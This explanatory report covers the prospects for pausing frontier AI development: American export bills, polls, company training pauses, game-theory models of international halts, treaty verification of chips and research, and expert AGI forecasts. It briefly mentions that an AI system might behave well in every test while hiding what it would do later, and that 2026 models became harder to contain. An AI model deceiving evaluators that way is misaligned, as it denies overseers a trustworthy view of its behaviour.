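Stricter American laws have become more likely since the Democrats' sweeping victories in November's midterm elections. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Congress is considering three bills on technology exports, which might become part of a defence law that must pass by the end of 2026. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict China's purchases of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Amodei and OpenAI support all three. The bills would hold back Chinese developers, and the longer lead might make American companies more willing to pause, but the bills would not require anyone in the United States to slow down.

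Local opposition to data centres restricts AI research indirectly. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, estimated in 2025 that local opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion over about two years. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, so they might accept a data centre that avoided these problems even if its models were more dangerous.

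Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. An interruption of a few hours would barely affect a training run, because developers regularly save their progress. Grid connection rules and construction pauses matter more, since they can delay a site for months or years. But companies can often build elsewhere, so the whole field would be held back only if many places refused new sites at once.

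Polls suggest that Americans would accept slower AI progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Respondents had to weigh safety against speed, so the result is more informative than a simple question about support for safety. But someone who accepts slower development might still oppose stopping it.

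The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked about something closer to a halt in a poll of 2,000 American adults, also in 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The 64% combines people who want a temporary delay with people who want a permanent ban. Neither poll covered whether people would still support restrictions if China continued, or how much the issue would affect their vote. Both polls came before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

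### How much research the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days altogether, about 7% of a year. If every developer stopped completely for 25 days each year, a goal ten years away would take about ten years and nine months. The actual delay must have been smaller, because much of OpenAI's research continued and its rivals did not stop.

A pause at the leading company delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. If Anthropic is two months ahead and stops for six weeks, the best model may arrive six weeks late. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same pause causes a delay of about two weeks. Lengthening one company's pause therefore adds less and less delay for the field, though it could harm that company more and more.

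The number of pauses is uncertain. Companies disclose only some of them, and Google, xAI or Chinese developers may have had undisclosed ones. Companies also postpone training for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or faulty software, and could describe these delays as precautions.

The timing of the pauses is more informative than their length. No leading developer is publicly known to have paused frontier training for safety between 2023 and 2025, even after the open letter. Two companies did so within about four months in 2026, after their models had become much more capable and harder to contain. If more capable models cause worse incidents, pauses could become longer and more frequent as research approaches superintelligence. So far, though, the companies themselves have decided when to pause and when to resume.

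## Models of an agreed international halt

A government that stopped its AI industry alone would give other countries time to catch up. An agreement between governments could prevent this, but only if each government expected to do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when that would be true.

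### The race as a game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) imagine two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, it has a 15% chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes enough care to remove that risk. A pause in this model therefore delays superintelligence but doesn't rule it out.

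Winning safely is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, a state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives each state a payoff of −C, so if C is 2, losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely would be good. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the outcome is moderately uncertain. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses has a 68% chance. Its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C), because 85% of its wins are safe and 15% end in catastrophe.

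These are the payoffs for either state at three values of C, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues:

| What the two states do | C = 0.5 | C = 1.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

When C is 0.5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.35 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs a treaty to make it stop. Racing is always better when C is below about 0.76, and pausing is always better when C is above about 2.16. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual pausing and mutual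 racing are both stable.

Trust matters most in this middle range. When C is 1.5, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 30% likely to pause too. When C is 1, it needs to be about 70% sure. Inspections that raise a state's confidence from 50% to 80% would change its decision when C is 1, but not when C is 1.5.

A smaller prize for winning also makes a pause easier. If the loser still got 30% of the winner's benefit, the two switching points would fall to about 0.23 and 1.22, so a promise to share the gains from superintelligence might help secure a treaty as much as fear of catastrophe would. An unequal race is harder to stop. If one state had an 88% chance of winning when both made the same choice, it would pause however small C was, but the weaker state would keep racing until C exceeded about 2.1.

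Nobody knows what value real governments assign to C. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but none measures how a government would weigh a catastrophe against winning, and the American president still opposes slowing down. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. It makes a good case that racing is not always in a state's interest, but a much weaker case that governments are close to the point where racing no longer serves them.

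### Limits on chips and training runs

Governments that would pause only if their rivals did would need a way to check that their rivals had paused. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that shows how much checking this might take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

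Their treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep the chips at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even at full speed, they would take two years to perform 10^24 calculations, so the owner of a small private cluster could not break the limit quickly.

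Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, data on electricity use and reports from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would have continuing access to the monitored sites, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant chips that could report how they were being used. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would have a veto. A state that broke the rules or refused to join could face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt its AI projects.

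It is unclear whether inspectors could find a secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its evidence that they could detect one with the power of 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites may be detectable too, though nobody has established how small. A hidden site with the power of just under 10,000 H100s, running at half speed, would pass the treaty's limit in a little over two days and could train a model as large as GPT-4 in about seven weeks. Researchers have also done little work on deliberate concealment. For example, nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect data centres on the seabed until *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

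### Why the treaty would also restrict research

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on computing. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years a run of 10^24 calculations would achieve what took about 240 times as many at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to lower it threefold every year. The limit on unmonitored chips would fall from 16 to one in about two and a half years, after which they would have to monitor home computers. Breakthroughs would be worse, because they come without warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered roughly two years of ordinary progress at once.

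Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, agrees that a cap on computing would not by itself pause AI progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce, but allow narrower work, such as research on self-driving cars.

Research is harder to monitor than large data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a secret project would need many more chips to find out which ones were useful. Few people are also able to advance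 the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban, including interviews with researchers, full-time inspectors inside AI companies and automatic checks of their code. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. American financial regulators already do this and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take 10 to 100 years instead of one.

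That would keep a limit on computing useful for decades, but Scher calls the guess speculative. AI systems that could do the research themselves might defeat the limit, since they are easy to copy and small ones can run on ordinary computers. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce before AI research is automated. However, constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a scientist that way.

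### The time left to catch a violator

Inspectors would have to discover a violation early enough for other countries to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time they would have in a scenario where one country leads another by six months. Gan assumes the inputs, taking several from a forecasting group's worked example, and does not present them as estimates of real countries.

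If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A country that secretly advances without being caught in time gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own research, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 1.0. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, the average payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). That falls to 2.5, the payoff for honesty, when *p* is about 32%.

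At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. That is longer than the original six-month lag because the follower has been learning mostly from the leader's discoveries, and it has less left to learn as it closes the gap. To have a 32% chance of catching the follower in that time, monitoring must uncover a violation in 31 months on average.

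However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a violation that begins later can proceed faster. If the follower began cheating one year into the pause, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and if it began after two years, in 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country's models had improved.

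Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches that amount after 18.9 months. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can never hold |
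| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can never hold |

The dates don't show how long a real treaty would last, but the reason for the decline applies more generally. As long as chips accumulate, a violator needs less and less time, so inspectors have to keep getting faster. A treaty that also stopped the growth in computing power would remove this problem. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder treaty partly because governments would be more likely to accept it.

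A 32% chance of discovery is also low if a single violation could be disastrous. It is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undiscovered 68% of the time. Inspectors would have to work six times as fast to cut that to 10%, at more than three times the cost either country would accept.

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, greater fear always makes pausing more attractive. But in one version of Gan's model, a race would lead to catastrophe 80% of the time, so at first a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this and cheat. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold for only about four months.

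### What happens when a halt ends

The chips that accumulate during a pause could also cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. After a 36-month pause, the leader would have 64 times as much computing power and could make the same progress in under four months. The pause would therefore delay the more advanced AI by about 22 months instead of 36, and people would have much less time to react to each new system.

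Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip production, or by raising the cap on training in small steps, as Finke suggests. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train large models, though they would still want some to run existing ones. Supporters of a pause add that safety researchers could use the time. In Gan's scenario, a joint two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to about 7%, despite the jump at the end. But this result assumes that the first country to finish makes the world safe from the other's systems. Without that assumption, the chance is 99% if both countries race and 79% if they pause first.

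Another worry is that if cautious developers stopped, less cautious ones would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a reason to include every capable country and restrict chip exports to those that refuse. A badly enforced treaty might be worse than none, because only the law-abiding would obey it.

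Some critics of an immediate halt would prefer a conditional pause. Developers would continue until tests showed that a system had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers and surviving there, and would then have to stop until they could show that it was safe. This would be easier to agree to, because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing, and safety researchers could meanwhile study more capable models. But it depends on tests that detect the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who uses it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

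### Could a pause become permanent?

A temporary halt might never end. Germany's permanent exit from nuclear power after Fukushima began as a three-month suspension of its older reactors. A halt on AI could also become permanent if governments required proof of safety before lifting it, because a system might behave well in every test while hiding what it would do later. The halt would also get harder to lift as chips accumulated, since ending it later would allow a bigger jump in AI capabilities. People who feared for their jobs might want to keep the ban even if the original danger had passed.

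Past treaties offer little guidance on when a halt should end. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Under international law, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no provision for leaving. Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would decide what developers must show before they can resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time any company has taken so far to build a large AI data centre.

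Governments could extend a pause beyond its fixed end date, but they might also fail to renew it. If a treaty came up for renewal every five years and had a 90% chance of surviving each time, it would seem secure at each vote but have only about a 35% chance of lasting through ten renewals over fifty years.

Opponents also argue that a very long pause would require a worldwide police state. At the present pace of improvement in chips and algorithms, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $540 in five years, so governments would have to watch almost everyone who owned a computer. The usual reply is that governments could keep dangerous training expensive by stopping chips and algorithms from improving. Stopping improvement in chips seems much less intrusive, because few companies can make them. But stopping improvement in algorithms would mean policing what scientists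 study and publish, so the objection still has considerable force there.

Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because as few as one to ten people might control it. The reply is good if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon and its makers could control it. But it would not justify keeping the same surveillance for centuries after the danger had passed.

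A treaty could last too long and still be too weak to stop all research. If most countries kept the ban for generations while one country or secret project carried on, research would succeed later and in a different place than it would have without the treaty. A treaty would prevent superintelligence permanently only if every capable government kept enforcing it indefinitely.

### Governments are not single players

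Both game models treat a state as one person with settled preferences. But a president may want a treaty while the army, the legislature and the largest companies oppose it, and the next president may withdraw. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections encourage leaders to make short-term decisions that may go against their country's long-term interests. Their model also has only two players, each of whom decides once. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. Gan suggests that renewing a pause repeatedly could make it easier to sustain, because a government that cheats today loses the benefits of future cooperation.

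The players also know the payoffs in advance. Real governments would disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even tests of existing systems are imprecise and often wrong. It isn't obvious whether such uncertainty would make governments more or less likely to keep an agreement. A government that wrongly thought it was falling behind might break one, but Roussel and colleagues suspect that not knowing who is ahead would generally make a pause more stable.

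Nobody has measured how quickly inspectors would discover a secret AI project, and Gan chose the cost of monitoring without evidence from real inspections. Gan also assumes that every reported violation is real and that both sides accept the finding. In practice, an inspector might see only an unexplained rise in a data centre's electricity use. The other government might restart its research in response, so monitoring could end the pause even if the rise had an innocent explanation.

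## What expert surveys and forecasting panels assume and predict

Some researchers tell respondents to ignore events such as treaties, wars and crashes when forecasting AI, and others let each respondent decide whether to account for them.

### How the questions treat interruption

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers include the same clause that Müller and Bostrom used to rule out "major negative disruption". According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions that year were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can at least compare the forecast dates across rounds.

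Müller and Bostrom attached the clause only to the question about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, not to the one about how soon superintelligence would follow. A respondent who expected a ban soon after the first human-level system could therefore have given superintelligence a lower probability, though nobody knows how many did.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then the year they would expect it if it did. Obstacles such as wars and bans should lower the first answer. The published year comes only from futures in which AGI does arrive, and Sandberg's forecasts of brain emulation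 are conditional in the same way.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can predict when the first general AI system will be announced. The question doesn't assume that research will continue uninterrupted, so a forecaster who thinks a ban is likely should choose a later date.

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in spring 2025. In it, an AI agent that continually improves itself appears in 2027, and AI surpasses people at everything by the end of that year. According to Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ*, the group's *AI 2040*, from summer 2026, includes a "Plan A" in which governments temporarily stop training the most powerful models under a deal, and prepare data centres and chip factories for a quick shutdown if anyone breaks it. The AI Futures Project recommends this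 plan, so the scenario is not evidence that the group expects governments to adopt it.

### The newest dates

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The clause about disruption presumably still applied, since AI Impacts hardly changes its questions. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the wait until that date fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one.

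The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

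The chance that experts assign to AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, half of 80%. They also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065 if AGI arrives this century, which become about 20% and 60%. On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.)

Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner. In February, the newsletter *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gave their dates as February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for the stricter standard. By late July, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 and October 2032, which is six months later for the weaker standard and nine months earlier for the stricter one.

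| Forecast | When asked | What has to happen | How it treats interruption | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Assumes none | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | No clause in the 2023 version | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | Counts only futures with AGI before 2100 | 2050 |
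| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A system meets the site's stricter standard | Sets no condition in the headline question | 2032 |

In a smaller survey in October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The sample is too small to give a precise date, but the median answer was clearly within five years.

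### How long from AGI to superintelligence

All these dates are for AGI or something like it. There is less evidence about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, and most of it is old. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

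The 75% depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median was 90%. The median among the most-cited AI authors was 50%, and they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of existing by 2050. Their answers imply at least a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2080, while the figures for all respondents imply at least 37.5% by 2070. Both estimates are minimums because they leave out cases where high-level machine intelligence comes later but superintelligence follows quickly.

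The Cybernews respondents also expected some delay. 6% thought that superintelligence already existed, about a quarter of the share who thought AGI did. Another 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take more than 25. Cybernews defined superintelligence as considerably exceeding the best human experts in a wide range of fields. This is a much lower standard than that of Genewein and colleagues, who compare superintelligence to an organisation of tens of thousands of experts.

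### Why the dates differ so much

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the Cybernews and Forecasting Research Institute results. A system could manage a wide range of intellectual tasks today and still fail to beat the best accountants, lawyers and engineers at 90% of their work. The AI Impacts standard is in some ways harder to meet than the institute's, since it includes physical tasks and requires lower costs than human labour. Yet the AI Impacts respondents gave an earlier date than the institute's experts, so definitions can't be the whole explanation.

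The same people can also give very different answers to similar questions. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for automating every task. The gap has narrowed from 69 years in 2023, but AI Impacts still can't fully explain it. A difference of three years between two groups of forecasters means very little when a change of wording can move the answer by half a century.

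Survey results also depend on who answers. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of surveyed Anthropic staff and 39% of surveyed American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The staff see new models before anyone else, but they also chose to work at a company whose plans depend on rapid progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The AI Impacts sample may include too few, because the leading companies now publish less in the venues from which it takes its respondents.

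Forecasters also disagree about how far to trust trends. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the earlier dates largely on METR's time horizons. The later dates allow for a compute shortage around 2028, systems that can't learn continuously and the possibility that he is wrong. He says regulation might keep AI out of workplaces, but he doesn't list a ban or a war among the reasons AGI might come late.

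People can expect an obstacle to AGI without expecting a long wait. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of respondents thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have believed both, so they presumably expected the breakthrough soon or thought it had already happened.

The institute's experts may be more cautious about the supply of data centres. In late 2025 they forecast (at the median) that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. These data centres also do ordinary cloud computing, so the capacity used for AI could grow considerably faster.

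Some of the disagreement comes from forecasts that don't measure what people think they measure. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* says that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would call AI progress "rapid" in 2030, but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest would not would answer 25%. The AGI question has a milder version of this problem, because it counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panel agree that it has. Panelists therefore have to predict each other's judgement as well as the technology.

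### How earlier forecasts turned out

Müller and Bostrom collected several older polls. In the early 1970s Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence, and 18% of the answers were 20 years or less, which proved too short. At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 82% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an even chance of AI that could do Nobel-level research by 2045. Now 91% of Anthropic's staff expect a discovery of that quality by 2030.

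Müller and Bostrom note that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. Their own median of 2040 was 27 years away, and the institute's 2050 is 24 years away. The AI Impacts series doesn't fit this pattern, because the predicted date moved closer in each later round. If the forecasters of 2016 had weighed the evidence well, later rounds should have been about as likely to push the date back as to bring it closer. Three changes are too few to show that the next will go the same way.

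Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score may overstate the progress because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and four earlier models had together solved three.

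Other results depend less on a few problems. The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In spring 2026 its median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Sudden jumps are one reason such forecasts are hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models becoming much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

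In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months. He says he underestimated progress too, although critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

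AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The anonymous site judges the other four wrong. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted earlier that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often such people are right.

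The two records are compatible because forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, while several of the forecasts that gave too early a date were about jobs or general intelligence. Forecasts of AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it are closer to the second kind, because a system has to do real professional work. It would therefore be a mistake to move the institute's 2050 date many years earlier just because experts underestimated progress on benchmarks.

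METR (2025) reports that experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely, so the speedup would have to come mainly from better algorithms. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled uses a different measure, but it makes the 8% look too low.

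Genewein and colleagues doubt that median dates are much use for making decisions. If progress is exponential or faster, a small error in the growth rate becomes a very large error in the forecast after a few years. A government may then learn more from the spread of a forecast than from its median.

### Adding a chance of a halt

The 2042 date can be converted into a forecast for a world in which research might end. Suppose it is right for an undisturbed world, and that research has the same chance of succeeding in each year if it has not succeeded before. A 50% chance over the 16 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2042 implies a success rate of about 4.3% a year. Adding a permanent-halt rate, as in the simple model described earlier, gives these results:

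| Yearly chance of a permanent halt | Success by end of 2042 | Chance reaches 50% in | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2042 | 100% |
| 0.4% | 49% | 2043 | 92% |
| 1% | 47% | 2044 | 81% |
| 2% | 44% | 2047 | 68% |
| 5% | 36% | Never | 46% |

A halt rate of 0.4%, close to what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's guesses imply, delays the 50% date by less than a year, and a rate of 1% delays it by about two years. Both delays are much smaller than the 56-year gap between the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations. A 5% halt rate has a much larger effect, because research is then more likely to end than to succeed. The effect also depends on how the forecast spreads the chance of success over time. If nearly all of that chance falls just before 2042, a 1% halt rate lowers it to about 43% instead of 47%.

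If all research stopped for five years starting now and then resumed at the old rate, the chance of success by the end of 2042 would fall to about 38%. A permanent-halt rate of 4% a year would lower it by the same amount. But success would still be certain eventually after the pause, whereas the 4% halt rate would reduce the eventual chance to about 52%.

This calculation treats progress and interruption as unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that the condition in an "if" forecast can be a clue about the world as well as a cause of what follows. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress fast or slowly, only fast progress would produce AGI by 2035, and governments ban research in half of the fast futures and a tenth of the slow ones. If all the bans were prevented, the chance of AGI by 2035 would be 50%. But among the futures where no ban happens anyway, the chance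 is only 36%, because more of those futures have slow progress.

Both numbers are reasonable answers to a question with the instruction "assume no disruption". The true chance of AGI by 2035 in this example is 25%, which is 36% multiplied by the 70% chance of no ban. Multiplying 50% by 70% would give 35%, which is too high. Surveys do not record which reading each respondent used, so nobody can correct for the difference afterwards.

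### Forecasts of a halt itself

Direct forecasts of how likely research is to stop would be more useful, but good forecasts of a moratorium or another AI winter are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute came fairly close in May and June 2026 by asking when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

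Blocking one release would not stop research, just as Anthropic's delay of Mythos did not. The forecast is therefore better evidence of whether governments will act than of how much delay they will cause. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that an early date for a restriction is plausible. Forecasters who expected a later restriction argued that companies would hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

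Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey, apparently the Cybernews one, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Respondents who want a slowdown may still think it unlikely. The 350 foreign-policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI. This is some reason to doubt that governments will organise an effective moratorium soon.

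Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI, expect that only a disaster would bring about a pause. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they call a formal treaty with China a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. They think an accident that killed a great many people, for example by cutting off electricity to tens of millions for a month, could lead the two presidents to negotiate an emergency pause directly, though neither side could yet verify that the other had stopped. They don't give a probability for a pause, so we can't take a halt rate for the table from this interview.

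AI systems might eventually provide such estimates cheaply. The best of them now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Experts expect gradual improvement. For now, AI forecasters are probably less reliable at predicting how long research would stop after a disaster than at predicting whether the disaster will happen.
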